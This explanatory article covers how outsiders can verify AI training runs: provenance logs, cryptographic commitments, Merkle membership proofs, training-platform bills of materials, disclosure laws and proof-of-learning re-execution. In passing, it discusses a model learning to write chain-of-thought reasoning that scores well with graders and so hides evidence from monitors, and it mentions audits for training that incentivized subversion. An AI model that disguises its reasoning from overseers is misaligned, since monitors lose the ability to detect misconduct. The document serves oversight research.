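# Verifiable records of AI training runs: how outsiders can check how a model was trained, and what that shows about alignment

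## Training runs, records and the claims outsiders want checked

A training run is the computation that turns a neural network's starting numbers into a finished model. Developers' records of a run include the data and code they used, the amount of computing power, and copies of the model saved along the way. A record is verifiable when someone outside the company can check it without taking the company's word. Regulators, customers and competitors want verifiable records because how a model was trained bears on what it can do and whether the developer followed the rules. It may also bear on the model's alignment, meaning whether its goals and behavior are what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching.

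The organisation that trained the model is the developer, or the "prover" in technical papers. The verifier, who does the checking, may be a regulator, an auditor, a customer, a rival or a foreign state.

The verifier needs a record of training because the finished model contains little evidence of how it was trained. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training that a customer has outsourced, reviews methods for finding traces of particular data in a model's final behaviour. These methods can help settle who owns a model or which data went into it, but they do not establish that the provider followed the declared process. Training a second model for comparison does not work either, because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two runs of the same procedure from different random starting points produce different, equally valid models. A full second run would also cost as much as the first.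 The verifier therefore needs records from partway through the run, which in most cases only the developer could have saved.

### Where the idea came from

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. The report listed several gaps, including a lack of traceable logs of how developers design, build and operate AI systems. It cited the flight data recorders on commercial aircraft as an example, noted that developers could already produce logs of training runs, and asked standards bodies to draw up requirements. OpenAI, where some of the lead authors worked, said it would look to adopt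 several of the report's ten mechanisms.

A year later, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a technical method for different purposes. Developers would log their intermediate weights so that a verifier could repeat chosen steps of the training. The owner of a stolen model could then prove that it had trained the model, and a company that sent training work to unknown computers could check the results. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes both uses and adds that the verifier could be a regulator.

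In the same month, March 2023, Shavit turned to regulation, asking in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* how a government could detect a large training run that broke agreed rules. He drew on nuclear inspection. The same kind of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or weapons material, and the same chips can train a harmless or a dangerous model. The two training runs differ at most in code and data, so an inspector who only looks at the building learns little. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) later listed proof-of-learning and the verification of training data and computing workloads as unsolved problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined what rival states would need to check each other's compliance.

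In 2026 developers began to promise evidence about training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine checkpoints and training data to test the claim "Training did not incentivize subversion", according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two days later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These claims concern how training affected a model's dispositions, and go well beyond what Jia and colleagues set out to prove. Tools for checking such claims still lag behind. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026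 workshop of more than 100 researchers that spent much of its time on models already in use and listed the assurance of training among directions for future research.

### How a model is trained and what the run leaves behind

A language model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, its weights (also called parameters). Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the start the weights are random and the output is nonsense. The developer then shows the model a batch of examples, measures with a single number, the loss, how wrong its outputs were, and works out for every weight which direction of change would reduce that loss. This set of directions is the gradient. Each weight moves a little way along it, and the next batch comes in. In the notation of Jia and colleagues, one such step is

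Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇Lᵢ₋₁

where W stands for all the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the average loss on the batch, and η for the learning rate, a setting that fixes how far the weights move. A large run repeats this step many thousands or even millions of times. No chip can hold all the weights of a large model, so the developer splits them into shards across many chips, which work in step with one another.

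In pretraining, which comes first and usually uses most of the data, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. All later training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer applies the same update to a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

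Reinforcement learning makes record-keeping harder because the model writes its training text during the run, whereas a developer can list a pretraining dataset in advance. A useful record of the reinforcement learning stage has to include the tasks, the graders' code, the exact input each grader received, and the scores.

Most of the records of a training run are in the developer's own files. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer can record and tie to the finished model: the identity and versions of the datasets, the training scripts, the software environment, settings such as batch size and random seeds, the type of chip, and the start and end times with a checksum of the logs. The developer can also keep checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment. Shavit calls the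 settings, the data in order and the checkpoints together a training transcript. Because the settings (including the random seed) and the data nearly determine the final weights, he thinks it plausible that a developer would find it very difficult to construct a second legitimate transcript that ends in the same weights. Much of what follows depends on this conjecture.

Training also leaves evidence partly or wholly outside the developer's files, including the chips' electricity use and network traffic, chip purchases, and employees' memories of their work. Outsiders can measure electricity use without the developer's logs, but they need the developer's permission to install a meter.

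### Hash, signature and commitment

Three cryptographic tools recur in almost every proposal for verifiable records.

A hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 string, or to rebuild a file from its string. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters fill about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and their SHA-256 string is 32 bytes long.

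A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature from the key and the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed exactly this file. The signature shows who vouches for the contents but not whether they are true.

A commitment is a hash of a record that the developer publishes, or gives to a third party, before anyone asks to see the record itself. The record stays private until the developer hands it over, when the verifier hashes it and checks that the two hashes match. If the record has changed since the commitment, they won't. If the content is short or easy to guess, the developer must add a random number before hashing, or an outsider could hash every possibility and see which one matches. A developer that commits to its dataset before training cannot edit the list after learning the auditor's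 questions without being detected. Committing the day before the audit does not rule out edits made in the preceding months.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a small working prototype. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings to a platform, which trains the model and records hashes and signatures during training. The platform then issues a bill of materials that a verifier can later use to check the files. The engineer does not write the record by hand, which removes the easiest way to falsify it. The prototype handles classification and regression on tables and images, which are much simpler tasks than training a language model.

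### An invented developer and its five claims

Suppose a company has trained a language model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation for pretraining as 6 × parameters × tokens, since each token takes about two operations per parameter to run through the model and about four more to compute the gradient. The total here is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over twice the figure Shavit lists for Google's PaLM model. The company has a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI training, and a verifier has observed the cluster for 90 days.

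The company makes five claims, one of each kind that outsiders commonly want checked.

| Kind of claim | What the company states | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Pretraining used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A longer run than the one declared |
| Data | The model learned from the declared 10 trillion tokens and no others | Data swapped, added or left off the list |
| Procedure | Automated graders never saw the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning | A grader whose input included the reasoning, even on a few tasks |
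| No other training | The cluster trained nothing else in the 90 days | An undeclared run on spare capacity |
| Identity | The model now answering customers is the recorded one | A substitute, or a version with further fine-tuning |

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model whose reasoning earns or loses points may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would leave people who monitor that reasoning for signs of misconduct with less evidence. The guidelines also recommend keeping transcripts of the agents' activity in write-once storage, so that nobody can edit them afterwards.

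For compute, data and procedure, the company declares what happened and a verifier tests the declaration. The claim that no other training took place is harder to check, because no quantity of genuine files from the declared run can establish it. Baker and colleagues build their whole framework on this division. One set of checks confirms that declared uses of computing power were as described, and another looks for undeclared uses, both in known data centres and in hidden ones. In the example, if each GPU performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the rate Shavit takes for NVIDIA's H100, the cluster could in theory perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The declared pretraining run accounts for roughly 8 per cent of that. Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical rate, and post-training and everyday use of the model take up some of the remainder, but the verifier has to find out how much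 of the gap these factors explain.

Identity, meaning which model version is running, is the claim closest to practical use. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving it as tractable with current methods and commercially useful, because a customer wants to know that the model on the server is the one that auditors examined. Methods for checking the training claims have so far worked on models much smaller than the invented company's. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a method that certifies training, data use and evaluation together, and tests it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The company's model is fifty times larger than the largest of these.

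### Authentic, complete, relevant

A verifier can ask whether a record is authentic, complete, and relevant to what they want to know. A record with any two of these qualities can still mislead.

An authentic record contains the files that the run used and produced. Hashes and signatures can reveal changes made to a file after the developer creates them, but not whether the file was false from the start. If the company in the example trains on one dataset and commits to another, every hash will still match. Detecting this requires a test that links the committed files to the weights, such as repeating a segment of training from its starting checkpoint to see whether the declared data produce the next checkpoint.

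A complete record leaves out nothing that shaped the model. Completeness is harder to show than authenticity because a missing item has no hash to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) gives an everyday example: a person can test whether a model will reveal information about them, but cannot verify that the developer never used their data. The invented company could leave out a short extra round of fine-tuning and hand over a genuine log of everything else. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens, enough text to change how a model behaves, would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the same rule. That is a thousandth of the pretraining run and, at the theoretical rate, ten minutes on the full cluster.

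Relevance concerns whether a record supports the conclusion drawn from it. Brundage and colleagues borrow from nuclear and aviation safety a scheme that separates claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two. A record supplies evidence, but someone still has to argue that the evidence supports the claim that matters, and that argument can fail even when the record is accurate and complete. Baker and colleagues make this point about rules on compute. A verifier may confirm that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, but whether that limit addresses the danger policymakers had in mind needs a separate analysis. Similarly, proof that no grader received the chain of thought would rule out one way of teaching the model to disguise its reasoning, but whether that reasoning is a faithful guide to the model's conduct depends on more than the graders' inputs.

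### What kind of developer wrote the record

A record's value also depends on who kept it. Suppose the invented company logs every input its graders received, hashes the log each night and sends the signed hash to the verifier.

If the company is honest but careless, this log is strong evidence. Its errors will be ordinary ones, such as a mislabelled dataset, an overwritten file, or a grader that receives the chain of thought because an engineer copied an old template. These mistakes aren't meant to mislead, so anyone who reads the log can usually spot them, and nightly hashing stops staff from secretly correcting them later. The main weakness is omission. A team may have launched a fine-tuning run that never reached the logging system, in which case the hashes would not cover it.

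A company that will lie when it is unlikely to be caught warrants more suspicion. Shavit borrows the cryptographic term "covert adversary" for a developer that may break a rule to its advantage, but only if it can still appear compliant. Such a company could pass the chain of thought to its graders but leave that field blank in the log, and the hashes would still match and the signature would still be valid. The log is then useful only to the extent that the verifier can check randomly chosen parts of it against other evidence, and that a mismatch would have serious consequences for the company. Regulators can impose civil and criminal penalties, and Shavit proposes treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. Detection need not be certain; his calculations for inspecting chips aim at a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run. The nightly hash still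 helps, because the company must decide what to falsify before it knows which night the verifier will check.

A state with large resources also wants to look compliant, and it has means that no company has. It can take chips apart, run a second data centre, instruct several firms to share one forbidden run, or put pressure on employees who might talk. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, so he wants inspectors to examine a random sample of chips for damage. The 2026 workshop participants similarly thought that signed reports from trusted hardware are probably not enough by themselves when the adversary controls the data centre. Penalties are also weaker for states. Brundage and colleagues note that no outside authority enforces arms control agreements, that states mostly respond to violations in kind, and that a state that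 suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat first.

Against such an opponent, the log of grader inputs is little better evidence than a letter of assurance, and the verifier has to rely on evidence it gathers or controls itself. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer, once fully built, to be able to verify compliance on its own. They also expect that a determined state could evade the chip, network and sensor layers until research on them has made substantial progress.

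## Logging where the training data came from

The invented company claims that its model learned from the declared 10 trillion tokens and no others. To support this claim, the company needs a provenance log, a record of where each part of the training data came from and what was done to it before training. Suppose the tokens come from 10 billion documents, most of them originally web pages, that average 1,000 tokens each, and the model saw each document once.

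### From source to batch

The log entry for a document starts with its source, such as a web address, a public dataset with its version number, a data vendor or the company's own users, followed by the licence or other terms under which the company may use the text. Purchased data are the easiest to check because the seller has records too. A publisher that sold its archive can sign a list of hashes of the files it delivered and name the contract that covers them. The log could still leave out where a vendor got its material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* counts vendors, contracts and the pay of data workers as part of the data supply chain, but cites no rule that requires developers to disclose them.

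For each web page, the log should record when the company's software downloaded it, whether the site displayed a notice refusing use for AI training, and a hash of the downloaded text. Only the company signs these entries. The page may later change, so a verifier may not find the same text online, though the website's server logs may show the visit. The company could omit a whole round of downloads, or have a contractor do the downloading and log only the result.

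Filtering removes spam, illegal material, personal details and other unwanted text. The company records and signs a hash of the filtering code, its settings, and the number of documents going in and coming out. Suppose it downloaded 40 billion pages, filtered out 24 billion, and then discarded 8 billion duplicates. Adding 2 billion documents from other sources to the remaining 8 billion pages gives a total of 10 billion. An auditor can check that the numbers add up at every stage, which would expose files that staff lost or counted twice. But a dishonest company can make false numbers add up, or leave out exceptions, such as a source that an engineer exempted from the filters by hand. Even a small exemption may matter, because a little harmful or even innocent-looking data can change how a model behaves.

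Removing duplicates can erase the record of where a document came from. A newspaper article may appear on the newspaper's site, which forbids AI training, and on a blog that copied it without permission. If the company keeps the blog's copy and deletes the other, the log shows a blog post with no restrictions. A careful log therefore includes the address of every copy, and the method and threshold used to decide that two texts are the same. Here too, only the company signs the entry.

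Synthetic data are texts written by another model. The log should record that model's name and version, the prompts, and the date. The other model's operator could check the entry against its usage records and countersign it, but the company training the new model may not want to ask. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, which gives a competitor a reason to leave the entry out. The other model also has its own training data, so the log is incomplete unless it links to that model's log.

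The company then mixes the sources and divides them into batches. The log needs to include each source's share of the mix, because a source repeated ten times has far more influence on the weights than a plain list of sources would suggest. It also needs to include the shuffling method and random seed, so that a verifier can work out which documents were in each batch. The company can sign this record before training starts and give its hash to a third party. The record would still omit any extra batches that never passed through the logged pipeline.

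Apart from the seller's list and a possible countersignature for synthetic data, every signature in this log is the developer's own. Signatures and deposited hashes show who made a claim and when, but not whether it is true. If staff download a collection of pirated books, enter it as "licensed from vendor X", sign the entry and deposit the hash that night, every later check of the hash and signature will succeed. The verifier will discover the lie only by asking vendor X for its records, or if someone on the data team talks. The signed entry is still useful then, because the company cannot change what it originally claimed. Checking whether the model learned from the logged documents at all requires separate tests on its weights.

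### Proving that one document is in the set, or is not

An author may want to know whether an AI company trained on her book, but the company will not release 10 billion documents to answer her. A Merkle tree lets the company commit to the whole collection with a single hash and later answer questions about individual documents.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes one design. The developer hashes each document together with a note of its source, licence and preprocessing. These hashes are the leaves of a tree. The developer joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash, called the root, remains. A third party can record the root before training begins. Changing any document or note changes its leaf and every hash above it, including the root.

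To prove that a document is in the set, the developer gives the verifier the document, its note and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. The verifier hashes the document and note, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and repeats this with each neighbour up to the top of the tree. If the final hash equals the recorded root, the document was in the committed set.

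The proof is short because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below. The invented company's 10 billion documents need 34 levels of pairing, because 33 levels hold at most 2³³ leaves (about 8.6 billion), while 34 hold about 17.2 billion. The proof for any one document therefore needs about 34 hashes of 32 bytes each, or roughly 1.1 kB. Doubling the dataset would add one more hash.

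To prove that a document is absent, the developer must sort the leaves. It hashes each text without its note and orders the leaves by text hash, storing the note's hash alongside. The author doesn't know what the developer wrote in its notes, but she can hash her own text and see where it would belong. Suppose, with small numbers for illustration, that her text hashes to 402,118. The developer shows her two leaves with the text hashes 402,091 and 402,130, and proves that both are in the tree and next to each other. Nothing lies between them, so her text is not in the set. The two proofs together need at most 68 hashes, about 2.2 kB.

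This works only if the leaves are in order. A developer that put one leaf in the wrong place could falsely prove that a document is absent when it is elsewhere in the tree. An auditor can rule this out by reading the hashes of all the texts and notes, about 640 gigabytes for the invented company, checking their order and recomputing the root. The auditor does not need to see the texts.

An absence proof rules out only exact copies. The company could alter the spacing in every book, which changes the hashes, and truthfully prove that the original files are absent. Cleaning up the text in an agreed way before hashing would prevent this, but it would not help with a paraphrase or a translation. The hash of either could fall anywhere in the order, so checking the neighbours of the original's hash would not detect it. Ruling out a paraphrase means comparing the original's meaning with that of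 all 10 billion documents, and there is no exact definition of how similar two texts must be to count as the same.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* treats this dependence on exact text as a key drawback of cryptographic methods, and suggests that these methods may suit items with one fixed form, such as metadata and training timestamps. Direct inspection of the data has a similar problem. The paper cites a lawsuit in which a US court allowed data owners to inspect OpenAI's training data, and notes that an inspector who only searched for matching passages would miss paraphrases, translations and copies with typos.

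### AIBoMGen and other records of how a model was made

A bill of materials for an AI model is a structured list of what went into it, including datasets, software and settings. The idea comes from the software industry, where companies list a program's components so that customers can check for faulty ones. In *AIBoMGen*, the prototype from January 2026, the training platform, rather than the developer's staff, compiles the list.

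Engineers can use the platform only through a restricted interface, and cannot log in to the training machines or run other code on them. While the model trains in an isolated software container, the platform records the input files, the configuration (such as the batch size and the number of passes through the data), the software environment, and the resulting model, metrics and logs. It hashes each file with SHA-256 and enters the hashes in a signed record that follows in-toto, a framework for documenting each step in a software supply chain. It then writes the bill of materials in CycloneDX, a standard format, and signs that too.

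A verifier can check the bill and the in-toto record together, check the record alone, compare one file with its recorded hash, or have the platform compare all the stored files with their recorded hashes at once. In the evaluation, these checks reliably detected unauthorised changes to the recorded files.

Producing the bill took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, however long training ran. On a single machine with a consumer graphics card, training took between 13 seconds for 5 passes through the data and 231 seconds for 100 passes, so producing the bill took about 3 per cent as long as the shortest job and under 0.2 per cent as long as the longest. The bill was also much smaller than the datasets and models it described. These tests don't show how much time or storage recording would take on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, where the files are vastly larger and many machines write them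 at once.

The verifier has to trust the platform and whoever runs it. One secret key signs every bill, so anyone who obtains it can issue false ones. An attacker could also defeat the system by breaking out of the container, finding a flaw in the interface or stealing a login, and the system does not yet raise alerts about suspicious activity. The platform does not examine the quality or purpose of the data, so it accepts poisoned or biased data that are valid in form. The bill covers only the training step, because the dataset is uploaded after it has been collected, filtered and stripped of duplicates, and the platform does not observe that earlier work.

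These limits matter more for a large developer. The platform accepts only approved TensorFlow workflows, because an engineer who could run arbitrary code could falsify the record. The invented company writes its own training code and owns its cluster. It would have to hand the run to an outside operator or run the platform itself, and if it ran the platform, it would again be signing its own record. The designers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. They also expect that engineers could later have more freedom if the hardware can sign a statement of which code it ran.

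Other records in common use give an outsider less to check.

| Record | Who fills it in | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer, by hand | Only whether the description is plausible |
| Signed model manifest | The developer, at release | Whether the downloaded files are the ones the developer signed |
| Bill of materials compiled after release | A tool that reads the developer's published files | Whether the list matches what the developer published |
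| Bill of materials from *AIBoMGen* | The training platform, during the run | Whether the dataset, settings and model are the ones the platform handled |

A signed model manifest lists the files in a release with a hash for each. Customers can use it to detect a corrupted or substituted download, but it contains no evidence about training unless the developer adds some. Akgül and colleagues' design includes a broader manifest that lists data sources, licences, filters and how batches are drawn, and a third party can record its hash before training. Tools that compile bills of materials after training cannot detect an unreported step because they have no record of the training itself. ALOHA, for example, compiles them from model pages on Hugging Face.

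Even the simpler records are not widely used. *AIBoMGen* cites a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials. Several formats also compete, chiefly CycloneDX and SPDX, and keeping a bill up to date takes work.

### What the law makes developers publish

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the six-page template that the EU's AI Office issued for these summaries in July 2025. The template has three sections. One covers the provider, the model and the broad types of data. Another lists data sources under six headings, including public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic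 data. The last covers how the provider respected limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

Few developers had complied by January 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored four published summaries, and Microsoft's similar document for its Phi-4 model, against 242 detailed criteria. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, scored highest, at 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. The Phi-4 document, which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act, scored 33 and 25 per cent. The scores measure how fully and clearly the developers answered the questions and do not come from an audit of the training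 data, so a well-written false summary could also score highly.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documentation, run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary or joined informal talks with the office. Providers that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risk fines.

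The public has less leverage. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints form excludes the duties on GPAI providers, so an author who suspects that a summary is false cannot use it. A company that builds a product on the model can complain through a separate channel, and staff and contractors with inside knowledge can report anonymously. Inside reports are probably the most useful when a summary leaves out a source, since a product company sees no more of the training data than the author does.

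California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Early drafts asked for "a description", but after industry objections legislators weakened the wording and accepted general ranges for the number of data points. The law does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

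The first disclosures were correspondingly vague. OpenAI listed categories such as publicly available data, data from partners and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some of its methods for acquiring and processing data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the OpenAI and Anthropic filings stop well short of describing specific datasets.

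xAI, the developer of the Grok models, objected even to this and sued to block the law, arguing that datasets are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. A federal district court ruled on the case in March 2026. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit appeals court, where it was still pending in July when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief supporting the law.

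xAI's objection has less force against a cryptographic commitment. The root of a Merkle tree reveals nothing useful to a competitor, yet it would hold the developer to one version of its dataset until a regulator or court asked to see part of it.

### Three disclosure fallacies

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, a January 2026 paper by Shen, Liu and colleagues, argues that data transparency laws are weak because of three fallacies, which it also calls gaps.

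The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose. For example, an author who wants to protect her copyright needs to know whether her book is in the dataset. The paper calls this membership access and finds that no current policy requires it. A general statement that the data include copyrighted works does not help her. A sorted Merkle tree could provide much of what she needs with little effort, unless the developer trained on a reworded version. An auditor judging whether the data represent the population would need more access, either to a large random sample or to the full dataset.

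The enforcement gap arises when nobody checks whether disclosures are accurate. The paper finds a discouraging precedent in nutrition labels, which campaigners for AI transparency often cite as a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found in 1994 that 48 per cent of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 it secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

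Claims about training data are harder to check than claims about the vitamins in food, because a finished model reveals little about what went into it. California's disclosure law, AB 2013, names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty, under another state law, is at most $2,500 per violation. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Developers who disclose honestly in California also risk copyright and privacy suits that could cost them far more than staying vague.

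The impact gap is the possibility that accurate disclosures change nothing. Customers may not understand them, or may have no alternative if every capable model was trained on similar data. Developers may also comply unhelpfully, for instance by listing thousands of sources without indicating which ones matter. When US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since over-reporting carried little risk of a penalty.

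The evidence for this last gap comes mostly from food, home loans and privacy notices. The AI laws are too new to show whether developers will respond the same way. The paper recommends designing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can interpret them for the public.

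## Re-running parts of a run to check it

The company itself made nearly all the signatures in its provenance log, so a verifier needs a way to test whether the logged data produced the weights. The most direct test is re-execution, in which the verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next segment of training with the declared data and settings, and compares the result with the checkpoint the company recorded at the end of that segment. If the company trained on something else, the two sets of weights should differ. The verifier repeats only a sample of the segments to limit the computation.

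Proof-of-learning, a protocol Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, checks a training run by re-running parts of it. Much of the later work attacks the protocol or tries to repair it.

### What the developer logs

During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps, where k is called the checkpointing interval. The developer also records which examples were in each batch, a hash of each batch, and settings such as the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights). The developer then encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a date. The date prevents a thief who copies the record from claiming to have had it first.

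The record can contain hashes of the training data instead of the data itself, so the developer can keep the data private until the verifier asks for particular batches. The hashes commit the developer to specific data. Without them, a dishonest developer could publish plausible checkpoints and look for data to fit them after somebody asked.

Checkpoints take up most of the space. If the developer goes through its dataset E times, with S steps each time, and one checkpoint takes up |W| bytes, then

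storage = (E × S / k) × |W|

Doubling the interval between saved checkpoints halves the storage, but the verifier must repeat twice as many steps for each segment it checks. Jia and colleagues also save the weights in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the storage again and adds very little error.

### What the verifier repeats

The verifier first checks the starting weights, which developers normally draw at random from one of a few standard distributions, such as a bell curve of a set width. The verifier uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the weights in each layer of the network could plausibly have come from such a distribution. This prevents a thief from presenting a stolen, finished model as a random starting point. Even a few training updates can make a model fail the test. When Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 failed after seven updates on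 average and ResNet-50 after one, when both were still barely better than guessing.

Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves from each pass through the data to check. Honest updates tend to be small, whereas splicing together two unrelated training histories leaves one large jump. Each pass in the ResNet experiments had 390 steps. Checking the largest update in each pass was enough to find a splice, while checking one random step per pass would have found it with a probability of only 1 in 390.

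For each update it picked, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, checks the hashes of the batches and repeats the k steps. It accepts the segment if the resulting weights are within a distance δ of the recorded ones. The tolerance δ allows for noise from hardware and software. It has to be larger than the error in an honest repetition and smaller than the distance between two models that separate developers trained on the same data.

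Jia and colleagues measured how far the weights from repeated training were from the original weights, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two separately trained models. When they repeated ResNet-20's training one step at a time, starting each step from the recorded weights, the distance was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, it was about 0.96. Starting each check from a recorded checkpoint keeps these differences from building up.

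If one training step costs C, then

verification cost ≈ E × Q × k × C

The full run takes E × S × C of computation, and the verifier repeats a fraction Qk/S of it. With 390 steps per pass (S), a checkpoint every 100 steps (k) and one check per pass (Q), that is about 26 per cent. The verifier also needs the data for the repeated steps. Jia and colleagues put the expected amount at |D| × [1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E], where |D| is the size of the dataset. Training the ResNet models took 200 passes through the images, so a verifier who repeats a quarter of each pass needs practically all of the images. A language model trained on each document once is easier to check in this respect, because a verifier who repeats 3 per cent of the run needs only 3 per cent of the data.

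Few developers start every model from random weights. The invented company, for example, started post-training its finished model from the pretrained weights. Jia and colleagues therefore require a proof for the starting model too, and for any model that came before it. Without this rule, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and claim to have drawn the starting weights at random. An honest developer's chance of passing falls as the chain gets longer, because it is the product of the chances at each link. If each of five proofs had a 95 per cent chance of passing, the whole chain would pass only 77 per cent of the time.

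### How many segments to repeat

Suppose the invented company's pretraining run processes 10 trillion tokens at 10 million per step, so it takes a million steps. Resuming training exactly from a checkpoint requires the optimiser's state as well as the weights. A common optimiser keeps two running averages for each weight, so the checkpoint stores three numbers per parameter. At four bytes per number, that is 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.2 TB for 100 billion parameters.

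Now suppose that 1 per cent of the segments are false, meaning that the declared data and settings did not produce the recorded result. The verifier picks segments at random. If N is the total number of segments, M the number of false ones and n the number that the verifier repeats, the chance of missing every false segment is

C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The verifier wants this chance to be 5 per cent or less.

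| Segments in the run | Steps per segment | Segments to repeat | Share of the run's compute | Storage for checkpoints | Time on 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 258 | 26% | 1.2 PB | 179 days |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 2.9% | 12 PB | 20 days |
| 100,000 | 10 | 298 | 0.3% | 120 PB | 2 days |

The times assume 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each GPU, which real clusters do not reach. The number of segments to repeat hardly changes as segments get shorter, because it depends mostly on the proportion that are false. The verifier's computation therefore falls roughly in proportion to segment length, while the developer's storage rises. At the cluster's theoretical speed, saving 100,000 checkpoints would mean writing 1.2 TB every six seconds. The verifier also has to load the checkpoints at both ends of each segment it repeats, which comes to between 0.6 and 0.7 PB in each of the three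 cases.

These figures hold only if the verifier always detects a false segment when it repeats one. If half of the false segments fell within the tolerance, the verifier would need to repeat about 600 segments instead of 300. The company must also commit to all its checkpoints before it learns which ones the verifier will pick.

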